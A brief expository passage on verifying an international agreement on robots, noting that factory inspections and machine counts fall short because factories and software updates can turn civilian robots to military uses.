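One advantage of an agreement on robots over one on AI models is that inspectors can visit factories and count machines. But a factory that makes delivery robots might be able to make military ones, and a software update can make the same robot do very different things. Inspectors would therefore also need to examine the software, and return whenever it changed.
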